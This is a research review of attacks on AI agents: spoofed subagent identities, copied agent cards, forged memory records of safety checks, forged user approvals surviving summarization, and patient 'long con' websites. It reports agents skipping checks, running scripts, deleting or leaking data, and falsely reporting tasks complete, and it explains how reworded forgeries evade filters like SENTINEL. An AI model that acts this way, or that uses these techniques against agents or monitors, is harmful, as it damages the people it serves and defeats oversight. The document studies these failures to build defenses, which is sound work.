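The orchestrator often had no contradicting evidence to consider. In OpenCode, 73% of tasks produced no evidence against any response when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and 49% produced none even when it had to consult all four. When at least one subagent gave unsafe advice, consulting all four cut the adoption of that advice from 64% to 34%. However, the share of these tasks in which the risk spread to the outcome fell only from 29% to about 24%. The extra subagents produced more evidence against the risky response but also more in its favor.

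When all four subagents had been consulted and a contradiction was on record, the risk spread in 13% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action and in 57% if it did so afterward. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the damage remained in 96% of cases.

### Different labels and different models

The orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The reversal affected later steps less. The share of tasks in which the dangerous subagent's response governed the actual changes rose from 18.1% to 25.3%.

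Mao and colleagues attribute these increases to the labels, but the models behind the labels could change too. Each task uses one of four line-ups:

- four copies of the orchestrator's own model
- four copies of its sibling from the other tier
- the orchestrator's own model and three models from other families
- the sibling and three models from other families

Each of the 63 task designs uses the same line-up of models in all 30 scenarios. A design with true labels can therefore have different models from its counterpart with false labels, and averaging over scenarios doesn't remove the difference.

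In the researchers' paired example for family labels, the version with true labels used one sibling and three outsiders, while the version with false labels used four copies of the cheaper sibling, all labeled as outsiders. Because the four labels were alike, they gave the orchestrator no reason to prefer the dangerous subagent to the others.

In the model-name example, the dangerous subagent moved from last to first in the list, and two other subagents had the false labels. The orchestrator may have called the dangerous subagent only because it was listed first. In most of the runs that the researchers describe step by step, the orchestrator called the first subagent in the list.

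The near tripling is therefore a difference between two groups of tasks, so we can't tell how much the labels contributed. A clean test would run each task twice with the same models in the same order and change only the labels. Combining all four line-ups with every setting would take 252 tasks per scenario instead of 63.

### Preferences for familiar sources

Other studies have isolated the effect of a label, although in choices about information and purchases rather than cooperation between agents. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers and product offers with equivalent content but different source names. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favored certain sources.

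The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little to reduce their preferences and sometimes strengthened them.

A preference for certain sources can be sensible. The models chose papers attributed to a leading medical journal 96% of the time for medical topics, but only 19% for computer vision. Their treatment of credentials was less sensible, as some judged a news outlet differently depending on whether the text gave its age or its founding year, which convey the same information.

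The form of a name mattered too. One model chose a well-known fact-checking service 80% of the time under its ordinary name but only 53% under its social media handle. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit such preferences, since a model may also favor a name that resembles one it prefers.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, looked for the same effect in real web searches by 12 agents for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met all the same requirements as the other plus one more, and counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two. The median rates at which the worse result won were:

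| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Worse result won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These findings could reflect real differences between websites that the requirements didn't cover, so the researchers also changed only the stated source and kept the titles and content fixed. For every model in every field, results did better when they carried a preferred source's name. Hiding the source weakened the preference.

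Song and colleagues also found that agents relied less on the source of a result when the researchers supplied information missing from it. An orchestrator that has seen little of its subagents' work may likewise rely on their names because it lacks information. If so, giving it more evidence about the work would help even if the names stayed visible.

### Proving identities and hiding them

Mao and colleagues tested three defenses against false labels, using Minimax-M3 as the only orchestrator. The first tries to prove which labels are true. Software compares each subagent's provider and model with a trusted list and gives the orchestrator an attestation of the result. The second hides the subagents' identities by replacing each label with a letter and deleting model names from the replies. The third requires a fresh check before every action that changes something.

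The researchers scored each defense on eight measures of failure, including final harm, in each of the three programs, which makes 24 comparisons. Lower scores are better.

| Defense | Final harm in OpenCode | Final harm in OpenClaw | Final harm in Pi | Comparisons improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | – |
| Proving identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 11 of 24 |
| Hiding identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 20 of 24 |
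| Checking before each action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 14 of 24 |

Proving identities raised final harm in all three programs. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the score is not the share of runs that ended badly. The grading model gives each run a safety grade s from 0 to 5, and the harm score is

H = 100 − 20s

A run that ends safely because the agents avoided the danger gets a 4, which is a harm score of 20. Only a run in which an agent actively blocks the attack gets a 5, which is a harm score of 0. An increase in the harm score can therefore mean more damage or just fewer active blocks. The largest increase, 6.5 points in OpenCode, is about a third of the 20 points between those two grades. The increase of 0.2 in OpenClaw is too small to mean much, especially as the researchers give no margins of error.

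In Pi, proving identities improved six of the eight measures, including awareness of security risks and the quality of checking, and worsened only final harm. All three defenses raised harm in Pi, so some of the increase may be unrelated to identity. A more telling result is that harm was higher with proven identities than with hidden ones in every program, by 6.0, 2.5 and 1.3 points.

Mao and colleagues explain the increase by saying that attestation keeps the label and makes it more credible. One of their eight measures scores how much authority an orchestrator gives subagents beyond what the evidence justifies. Proving identities raised this score by 1.0 point in OpenCode and 0.2 in OpenClaw, and left it unchanged in Pi. The explanation is plausible, but these changes are small and come from a test with one orchestrator, so they support it only weakly.

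### How a genuine label can mislead

The attestation in TRUSTFORK confirms which model a subagent runs on. The dangerous subagent passes this check because its model is genuine and only its private instruction is harmful. As with attested hardware, a valid result identifies what is running but doesn't show how it will behave.

Suppose that one subagent in four is dangerous, that all honest subagents pass the identity check, and that a share f of dangerous ones fail it. The chance that a subagent is dangerous even though it passed is then

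P = (1 − f) / (4 − f)

If 80% of dangerous subagents are impostors who fail the check, the probability P that a subagent that passes is dangerous falls from 25% to about 6%, so passing is good evidence of safety. In TRUSTFORK, the dangerous instruction doesn't affect the check, so the share f of dangerous subagents that fail it is 0 and P stays at 25%. A rational orchestrator would be as careful with the subagents after the check as before it.

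An orchestrator that favors its own model family may not react this way. If it suspects that half of all labels are false, it has a reason to give a family label only half the weight it otherwise would. Authenticating the label restores its full weight. The orchestrator then knows which model it is dealing with, but its preference for that model is not evidence that the subagent's instructions are safe, so authentication can strengthen a bad reason for trust.

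Proof of identity can still keep unapproved models out and let an owner trace damage to whoever caused it. Neither use requires the orchestrator's language model to see the names. Program code could check every subagent against the list and then identify each one to the model only by a letter. The hiding defense already keeps the true identities in the software, so adding the check would be a small change, though the researchers didn't test the combination.

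### Costs and limits of hiding

Hiding identities most clearly affected the orchestrator's awareness of security risks, where the failure score fell by 6 to 9 points in all three programs. But final harm rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi and fell only in OpenClaw, so better handling of the task along the way didn't reliably lead to a safer outcome.

In one run in Pi, all four subagents were copies of the same model with hidden identities, and their task involved a web page containing an instruction to delete a file. The subagent assigned to do the work followed the instruction, and the subagent assigned to check the work read the same page and followed it too. Hiding their identities couldn't help because the checker had the same weakness as the worker.

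Hiding identities also increased the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 270 seconds, though it made almost no difference in OpenClaw. It prevents the orchestrator from using a name that is informative, for instance when one model is known to be much better at the job. Performance on a small trial task would be a better guide than a name, but running the trial would take extra resources.

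Requiring a check before acting was even slower in OpenCode, at 341 seconds, and didn't guarantee a second opinion, because the software accepted a check by the same subagent that would make the change. The defense improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and in Pi but worsened six in OpenClaw. Orchestrators in OpenClaw received a safer response in only 20% of tasks, compared with 66% in OpenCode, so they often had little to compare with the risky response.

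### Copied agent cards

TRUSTFORK gives the orchestrator a fixed list of four subagents. On an open network, an orchestrator has to find subagents first, often through the Agent Cards they write about themselves. These cards follow Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard Google released in 2025. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could pick out a genuine card among near copies. A copy might differ from the original in its web address, its version number, or a single letter swapped for an identical-looking one from another alphabet.

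With ten copies beside each genuine card, five models from 2025 or earlier chose wrongly in 82.0% of travel tasks, 81.6% of healthcare tasks and 82.8% of finance tasks on average. These rates sound alarming, but an agent that picked at random among one genuine card and k copies would be wrong with a probability of

k / (k + 1)

For ten copies that is 91%. A separate test with fewer copies gave results at or above this level:

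| Copies | Wrong choices in the test | Wrong choices by random picking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

It isn't surprising that the models could hardly tell the cards apart, because the basic instructions asked for the card best suited to the task without mentioning fakes, and the cards had no signatures to check. Choosing a copy with a newer version number might even seem sensible. The test shows that an attacker who can fill a registry with copies will often be chosen, and that reading the cards more carefully is a poor defense. Checking for a signature from a known publisher would be a much better defense.

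Li and colleagues also tested agents whose own cards listed harmless skills while the software behind them did something else. The wider system never detected the mismatch, and its scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance. The researchers recommend cryptographically binding an agent's identity and abilities to its card. Binding identity would stop the copies, but not a registered agent that misbehaves under its own name. An attestation of the agent's abilities would help only if someone had tested them.

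A2A allows signatures on cards but doesn't require them, and even a signed card can contain deceptive claims. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million domains and found only 310 valid public cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained instructions for other agents to make its product their top recommendation.

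To catch such cards, the researchers had language models screen each one before an orchestrator could act on it. The best model detected 97% of the manipulations they had inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the unaltered ones. On the 310 public cards, GPT-5.5 agreed best with the reviewers. It caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 5% of the harmless ones. About a third of its warnings were false because harmless cards are far more common. Such screening can find pushy or inconsistent text, but a short, plausible lie about an agent's abilities would probably get through.

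### Requests from fellow agents

A subagent can also misplace its trust in the agent that gives it work. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that all 18 models they tested complied with harmful requests passed on by a fellow agent, including models that had refused the same requests from a user or a document. The label in this case is the sender's position as a fellow agent, which an attacker does not need to forge if that agent has itself been deceived.

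The contrast comes from only a few models. One had refused the user's direct request and three had refused the request in a document, so about 94% and 83% of the models, respectively, had already complied. The models all date from July 2025 or earlier. Even so, a subagent has little reason to be more lenient with a fellow agent than with a user, since the other agent may only be repeating something it read.

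## Forged records of checks that never took place

An agent that relies only on its own notes can repeat something false. If an attacker can write to those notes, a forged record of a check or approval that never took place may lead the agent to skip the real check.

### Why an agent skips a check

A language model keeps nothing from one task to the next, so an agent with lasting memory stores notes in a database outside the model. When a new task arrives, the agent's software finds the few notes most similar to the request and adds them to the model's input. Some notes contain facts, and others record work the agent has done, such as validating a hospital's data feed last Monday.

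If that note is true, validating the same feed again wastes time and money. Suppose that repeating the check costs c, that a share q of such notes are false, and that relying on a false one costs L on average. Skipping the check is then cheaper if

q × L < c

If a check costs 10 cents and a bad import costs $500, skipping the check saves money on average as long as q, the share of notes that are false, is below one in 5,000. It may well be that low when nobody is attacking the agent. But an attacker who knows that the agent skips checks has a reason to raise q, and the agent can't see that it has changed.

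*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 100 ordinary tasks, an agent for patient records retrieved notes on its earlier reasoning 98% of the time and used the retrieved notes 63% of the time.

### A false history for a patient-record agent

The same researchers designed FARMA, an attack on these notes. The attacker can write to the agent's memory, perhaps through a compromised plug-in or a memory that several users share, but can't change the model or its instructions, or watch the agent work.

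In the main test, the agent imports batches of patient data into a clinical database. Before each import, it must check patient identifiers, data types, the plausibility of clinical values and compliance with privacy rules. The attacker plants three entries stating that an earlier stage has already done these checks. The entries contain no commands, so a filter that looks for suspicious ones finds nothing. The attacker also labels the entries as the agent's own work and as verified. These labels are only text supplied by whoever writes the entry, like the display name that fooled Ash.

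The attacker then adds ten more entries, each citing the earlier ones as precedent. The number of cited runs grows with each entry, and the last entry cites twelve, none of which took place. The added entries make a search of the memory more likely to return a forgery. They also defeat A-MemGuard, a defense that discards entries that disagree with the majority. As in a Sybil attack, one source appears to be many, so the forgeries become the majority.

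An attack counted as successful if the agent performed the check with a clean memory and skipped it with the poisoned one. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination. They also tested two other kinds of agent and their own defense, SENTINEL.

| Agent's task | Model | No defense | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing patient records | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Importing patient records | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 0% |
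| Importing patient records | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answering questions with a search tool | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 38% | 0% |

Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the evidence each agent could see. The patient-record agent chose between importing directly and validating first, and nothing in its input contradicted the forged notes. The question-answering agent could see two retrieved passages, and the shopping agent three product listings. The measure may also explain part of the difference, since an agent that sometimes skips the check even with a clean memory can't reach 100%.

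All three models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones, but planted memories in general still work. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. The attacker couldn't access the memory directly and only added an instruction to something the agent read, such as an email. Depending on the memory system, the agent later acted on the instruction in 15% to 46% of task sequences, and in 30% to 71% after another model had tuned the text to that system. These attacks planted instructions rather than false records of checks, so they don't show that GPT-5.6 would accept FARMA's forgeries.

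Results from *MemoryDojo* also suggest that the patient-record test favored the attacker. When the memory already held about 50 genuine conversations, the tuned attack affected at most 5% of later tasks with any of the five systems, largely because searches returned the planted text less often. In the FARMA study, the clean memory was empty, so searches probably had little genuine history to return instead of the forged entries.

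### Judging a record by its wording

SENTINEL screens entries before the memory stores them. It has five layers, but only the last one matters against FARMA. Without that layer the attack succeeded in every patient-record trial, while removing any other layer made no difference. The last layer gives each entry a score of

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

and rejects it if F is above 0.5. Each s is a signal between 0 and 1. The signals cover an outside source that presents its text as the agent's reasoning, a claim to more earlier runs than the memory contains, a high density of stock phrases, an implausibly perfect record, and an opening typical of the forged logs. An entry must therefore trigger at least three signals before SENTINEL rejects it.

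SENTINEL raised no false alarms on 326 genuine traces, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. But four of its five signals depend mainly on how the attacker phrases the entry. Karamchandani and colleagues tried a version of FARMA that paraphrased its entries to avoid the known patterns, and they acknowledge that SENTINEL gave no significant protection against it.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, took this further. They gave a language model the list of signals and had it write forgeries that avoided them. Its first batch of eight notes contained at least one that got past SENTINEL and persuaded the agent, for each of three models. In a larger comparison, they used forgeries that they had reworded by hand and ran 300 trials per model across the same three kinds of task:

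| Reworded forgeries | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98% | 98% | 44% |
| SENTINEL | 100% | 99% | 44% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SENTINEL here means the researchers' reproduction of its last layer. It stopped all of the original forgeries and essentially none of the reworded ones.

SENTINEL also rejected genuine notes. Rahman and Kim wrote notes in three styles about checks that had really run, and SENTINEL discarded those that read like a formal audit log. As a result, the agent repeated 33% of the checks it could safely have skipped, and an agent built with LangChain, a common toolkit, repeated 50%. One of the three styles read like an audit log, so the 33% reflects the mix of notes in the test rather than how often real agents write that way. The first study may have found no false alarms because few of its 326 traces looked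 like audit logs. The problem is still real, because a careful agent and a forger have the same reasons to write in the style of an audit.

The three models in this second study are also from 2024. Rahman and Kim argue that stronger models are easier to fool because they understand subtle hints better, and that the threat will grow as models improve. But one small model that often missed the hints is weak evidence for a trend.

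Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When History Lies*, found nearly the opposite. They inserted misleading history into airline and retail conversations, including unsupported claims that a step was complete, and measured how often models took the right next step. That rate fell by 20 percentage points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 15 for one with 8 billion and 6 for one with 32 billion. Most of the insertions were stale or mistaken details rather than forged checks, so both results can be right.

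### Comparing the claim with what ran

Proof-of-Execution Memory ignores the wording of notes. The program that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate ledger, and it adds an entry whenever a safety check actually runs. Each entry i contains the action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ, the step number tᵢ and a code

mᵢ = HMAC(k, aᵢ, xᵢ, tᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret key k. Each code depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Before letting the agent skip check S for subject x, the program looks for an entry with a = S and x as its subject in an unbroken chain. If it finds none, it runs the check.

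No forgery succeeded against this defense, and it always allowed a skip that a genuine entry supported. It also stopped the researchers' attempts to write a ledger entry without the key, to rely on a check of a different data source, and to claim that the source was exempt from checks. The lookup took about 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 entries in the ledger, compared with 1.2 seconds for a call to the language model.

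Rahman and Kim tested simpler defenses too. Signing each note didn't help, because the attacker works through a plug-in that is allowed to write and sign notes. Reworded forgeries succeeded against signing 99% of the time on both GPT models. Repeating every check stopped every attack but lost all the savings from memory.

The 0% follows almost directly from one assumption, that the attacker can write to the agent's memory but not to the ledger. An attacker who gets the key, or who can make the trusted program record an action, defeats the defense. The assumption is reasonable for a hijacked plug-in with access only to the memory database, but poor for an intruder who controls the whole server.

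The ledger also protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it. Rahman and Kim point out that an old entry permits skips forever, even if the data have since changed. The entries they describe also have no field for the outcome, so a validation that failed would seem to justify a skip just as one that passed would. A developer could address the last two problems by recording the result and a hash of the data.

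### Who keeps the record

This ledger can protect an honest owner from a false memory, but it isn't proof to an outsider, because the agent's own software writes it. The seller in the opening example holds the key and so could enter twelve audits that never happened, all with valid codes.

*Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the harness (the software that drives the agent) wrote the record. People and models who read such records could often tell what had gone wrong in a run, but even the best of them noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in the same study, a chain of hashes over the harness's own log revealed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

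Zhao proves a general version of this under simple assumptions. If an agent's owner could leave out a forbidden action without changing any independent record, no sound method can conclude from the records that every action followed the rules. One violation disproves that claim, but confirming the claim requires a second record that no relevant action can bypass. In an invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes every signature check, but the company's mail gateway shows four.

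Approvals need the same care. In another part of the example, the agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no matching entry. Zhao counts this as a violation because the company's policy requires a person to approve the exact recipient and attachment through that server. If an agent kept its own record of approvals, a forged approval would be hard to tell from a real one.

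Several designs supply a second record. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent's tools signs a receipt for each use, so a missing receipt exposes a false claim of use. This helps when the model invents a check but not when the owner is dishonest. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that each service the agent deals with sign a receipt and post it, encrypted, to a public log. Under this design, the auditing firm would sign a receipt for each of the seller's audits, and the seller would need the firm's key or cooperation to fake a receipt.

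### Outside text that passes for the agent's own work

FARMA requires write access to the agent's memory. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a similar effect using text that anyone could post. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to review a stranger's proposed change to a program and accept it if it is safe. The agent first reads the stranger's description of the change and should then fetch the code.

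The attacker's description imitated the format that the agent's software uses to record tool use. It appeared to show that the agent had already fetched the code and that the code was harmless. The model mistook this for a step it had completed itself and approved a change it had never read. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three asked the user for permission before accepting the change, but the reasons they displayed came from the fake review.

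These demonstrations did not measure a success rate. To measure one, the researchers tested forged details such as a false sender on an email. An agent running on GPT-5.2 fell for 49% of 108 such attacks but only 0.2% of 935 attempts to inject an instruction. The model had evidently learned to ignore instructions in outside text, but a false statement about where something came from contains no instruction. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter for injected instructions, detected none of the 108 attacks.

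Only one defense stopped all of the attacks. It tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. Under this defense, the agent completed 37% of its ordinary tasks, down from 87%. When the defense was instead to add an unpredictable code to the name of each data field, the agent completed 83% of tasks, but 29% of attacks still succeeded. The models in these tests date from late 2025 or earlier, so they are newer than FARMA's but not current.

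### Agents that remember their own objection

Long sessions give attackers another way to forge records. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, the agent's software has a model summarize it and then discards the original. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) studied nine coding agents that do this. Five of them first turn the conversation into plain text in which only a label shows who wrote each line. If the agent reads a web page containing a line with the user's label, the summary may record that line as the user's approval. This happened in 87% to 100% of tests on those five agents and in none on the other four, which store the sender separately from the text.

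Dabirsiaghi then ran the whole attack on one of the five, an agent called pi, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The user wanted help with a failing test, and a setup guide on the web recommended running a script. In all six sessions with a forged approval in the guide, the agent at first inspected the script and did not run it. After the software summarized the conversation, the user only asked what came next, and the agent ran the script in three of the six sessions. In six sessions without the forged approval, the agent ran the script before the summary in one and still refused after the summary in the other five. In one of the three successful attacks, the summary kept every risk the agent had found but replaced its refusal with the user's supposed approval.

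Another experiment tested whether an attacker could also forge the missing check. Each conversation now contained the agent's thorough inspection of the script and its explicit refusal to run it. The attacker's page contained a forged approval, a forged inspection that found the script safe, or both. The fullest version had both, plus a fake tool result to support them. Agents using GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna ran the script in only 1 of the 40 sessions with a forgery. That session was one of the ten with the fullest version. Dabirsiaghi's figure of 1 in 50 includes ten sessions with no forgery.

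The forged approval still entered 27 of the 30 summaries where it could have appeared. Dabirsiaghi attributes the difference to what a model can check. A claimed inspection should match the tool results elsewhere in the conversation, and Terra flagged the mismatch in its summaries. A user's approval can come without any other trace, so the model has nothing to compare it with.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researcher scripted the objection and made it stronger than many real ones would be. In the five Luna sessions with the fullest forgery, a keyword search found the objection in only one summary, yet four agents still didn't run the script. The search may have missed objections that were worded differently, or the agents may have had another reason for caution. The script was also harmless, whereas in separate live tests agents never ran one that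 stole passwords or keys, even when they believed the user had approved it.

These studies suggest that agents most readily believe a false record when it appears to come from themselves or their user and nothing else they can see contradicts it. The patient-record agent had only the forged notes to go on and always skipped its check. Agents that could see search results or product listings skipped theirs about half the time, and the GPT-5.6 agents almost never gave in when the conversation contained their own objection. The models and tasks differ too much to say how much each factor contributes. But contrary evidence would probably help more than a general instruction to be suspicious, since the pi agent was suspicious enough to refuse the script until the summary changed what it remembered.

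A program that summarizes an agent's conversation still has the user's real messages, so it can check each supposed approval against them. Dabirsiaghi found that such a check caught 77% of forged approvals and wrongly removed the user's name from 2% of legitimate statements, though nobody has tested it against an attacker who imitates the user's wording. The program could also copy the agent's refusals and their reasons unchanged into every later summary. It would have to check the user's messages for a real approval and drop the refusal if it found one, or the agent would keep refusing a script that the user had since allowed.

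## Genuine help used to prepare a fraud

An attacker who lets an agent run real checks and get good results doesn't have to forge a record of checks. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *The Long Con on the Web* on coding agents, which write and run software and can operate business systems. A website gives the agent correct help several times and then presents a harmful action as the next step.

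### Five correct pages and a false one

In one test case, a company asks its agent to connect an order system to a messaging service. The agent searches the web and finds the attacker's software marketplace, which supplies a working connector. The agent finishes the task by following five pages of working instructions for installing, setting up and testing the connector. On a sixth page, the attacker claims that a compatibility rule requires an extra package. The agent loads the package, which lets the attacker run code with access to the company's orders, and reports that everything is done.

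Only the marketplace's authority and the rule were false. The agent could check the first five pages by seeing whether the software worked, but it could not confirm or refute the rule from anything on its own machine.

Correct help is good evidence of competence but poor evidence of honesty, because a patient fraud gives correct help too. Suppose that a share π of websites are frauds of this kind, which make no mistakes until they strike, and that an honest website gets each step right with probability a. After k correct steps, the chance that a site is fraudulent is

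P = π / (π + (1 − π)aᵏ)

If 1% of sites are patient frauds (π) and an honest site gets each step right 95% of the time (a), five correct steps raise the probability that a site is a fraud (P) from 1% to about 1.3%. The probability rises because the five steps rule out some honest but careless sites, while the patient frauds get every step right.

### The 56 test environments

Xu and colleagues built 56 simulated business systems by combining eight kinds of work, such as procurement, software releases and personnel records, with seven kinds of harm. The companies and brands were fictional, and the agents used a local search engine. The task prompts stated a goal without urgency and did not specify how much to trust websites. Every task had a slower, legitimate route that avoided the harmful action.

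The server recorded an attack as successful only if a planned change occurred in the system, whatever the agent reported. Downloading a package therefore did not count unless the agent also ran it. Each agent had up to two attempts per environment, and a harmful result in either one counted.

| Agent and model | Environments where the attack succeeded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 48 of 56 | 85.7% |
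| ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 38 of 56 | 67.9% |
| QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus | 34 of 56 | 60.7% |

In a control with six helpful pages and no harmful request, no agent took the harmful action.

Allowing two attempts makes these rates higher than the rates for a single attempt. If the attempts are independent and R is the reported rate, the average rate per attempt lies between

1 − √(1 − R) and R

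That is between 62% and 86% for Codex and between 43% and 68% for ZCode. The lower figures apply if all environments are equally difficult, and the upper figures apply if the attack always works in some environments and never in others.

### Which harms succeeded

| Harm | Successes in 24 tests (8 environments, 3 agents) |
|---|---|
| Sending a commitment or notice in the company's name | 24 |
| Altering payments or important records | 18 |
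| Deleting data permanently | 18 |
| Leaking data | 17 |
| Running untrusted code | 16 |
| Weakening security controls | 14 |
| Granting access | 13 |

The figure of 16 for untrusted code can be calculated from the other totals. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents pay too little attention to whether an action reaches outsiders or can't be undone. Requests to weaken a safeguard are more likely to prompt caution because they conflict more openly with ordinary rules.

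The study's description of the individual agents conflicts with these totals. It says ZCode resisted outside commitments and deletions almost everywhere and QwenCode often resisted outside commitments, but both agents sent the commitment in all eight environments. ZCode can't have resisted deletions almost everywhere either. QwenCode's figure for deletions is 4 of 8, so it accounts for 4 of the 18 successful deletions whether the figure counts successes or failures. Codex accounts for at most 8, so ZCode must account for at least 6 of a possible 8.

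The same passage describes attempts to weaken ZCode's security controls as comparatively successful, but gives a figure of 2 in 8, far below ZCode's average. All of this makes sense if the fractions are correct but the words for success and failure are swapped. ZCode would then have best resisted attempts to weaken security controls, and QwenCode would have been relatively good at refusing to grant access. The overall success rates don't depend on this passage.

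### How much the earlier help contributes

The main results compare the long con with four rival attacks that put a harmful instruction on a web page without helping first. The best rival averaged 32.1% across the three agents, against 71.4% for the long con. But only the long con included earlier help in that comparison. In a separate test on Codex and ZCode, Xu and colleagues added the same help to two of the rivals, EIA and EVA. EIA writes an instruction to suit the page around it, and EVA improves its wording through repeated trials.

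| Attack | Codex, no help | Codex, five helps | ZCode, no help | ZCode, five helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long con | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| EIA | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| EVA | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

Earlier help made all three attacks more successful on both agents. On ZCode, it also explains much of the long con's advantage over EIA. The long con leads by 42.9 percentage points when only it has earlier help, but by 12.5 points when both attacks have it. On Codex, the lead narrows only from 62.5 points to 53.6. When neither attack has any help on Codex, the long con succeeds in one more environment than EIA, out of 56.

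The final page combined five forms of persuasion: a cited policy, a shortcut, a threatened loss, a deadline and official-looking branding. Xu and colleagues removed them one at a time while keeping the site's five earlier acts of help. Without the policy, the attack's success rate fell to 12.5% on Codex and about 41% on ZCode. Removing any one of the other four gave a rate of 18% to 29% on Codex. On Codex, an unknown site that cited a policy succeeded 25.0% of the time, more often than a site that had helped five times but cited none.

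The help and the policy must therefore reinforce each other on Codex. If each simply added a fixed amount to the success rate, the rate with neither would be

S(neither) = S(help only) + S(policy only) − S(both)

where the other forms of persuasion stay in place throughout. For Codex this gives 12.5 + 25.0 − 85.7 = −48.2%, which is impossible. For ZCode it gives about 11%, which is possible, so the two effects might simply add up there. The study did not test the attack with neither.

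Even this doesn't establish that the agents came to trust the website. By the sixth page, an agent has installed the site's software and followed its instructions five times, so it might take the harmful step simply because that step fits the work in progress, without relying on the site's record. A better test would have one website give the help and an unrelated one make the harmful request. If the attack succeeded just as often, the requesting site's record could not be the cause. Xu and colleagues claim only that the behavior resembles trust, and they leave open what happens inside the model.

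*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) distinguishes between making an agreement and having it cited later as a reason to act. A small model, Qwen3-4B, prepared briefings with the help of other agents. One of them asked it to release a briefing, although the user had not approved the release. When the model had previously agreed to prepare the briefing, it requested the release in 26 of 60 cases. When the other agent also cited that agreement as a reason, the model requested the release in 58 of 60. Citing the agreement led to an unauthorized request in 32 of the 60 matched pairs and never prevented one.

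But when there was no earlier agreement, the model made the unauthorized request in all 60 cases. Past cooperation therefore doesn't always make an agent easier to exploit. The agreement in this test included a promise to verify claims only with evidence, which may have made the model more careful until the other agent used the agreement against it. This explanation is uncertain because the conversations with and without an agreement also differed in other ways.

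### A more cautious older model

Xu and colleagues also ran the attack on ZCode with the older GLM-5.1. The attack succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The older model ran more checks of its own and refused suspicious actions more often, while the newer one moved quickly from one step to the next.

This shows that a newer model isn't always safer, but age may not explain the difference. "Flash" usually denotes a faster and cheaper version of a model, so the two may also differ in size. The study also doesn't report how many ordinary tasks GLM-5.1 completed. If it completed fewer, it may have seemed cautious partly because it didn't get far enough to do harm.

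Xu and colleagues also tested whether agents would find such a website on the open internet. They published only the harmless help pages and let ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash search for itself. It found the right site in 46 of 56 tasks and used its advice in 43. In the other ten, different pages with similar titles ranked higher. The researchers conclude that the attack remains effective on the public web, but this test had no harmful page, so it shows only that an agent can find and use an attacker's help.

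The attacker also has to prepare for a particular task, which requires knowing how the company does it and what its software can do. This is easier for popular commercial software than for a system that only one company uses.

### Tools that turn harmful later

Software tools can follow the same pattern. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, uses the term "rug pull" for a tool server that starts out useful and trustworthy and later changes its behavior. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case from 2025, in which a package called postmark-mcp had fifteen clean versions before an update began sending message data to an unauthorized address.

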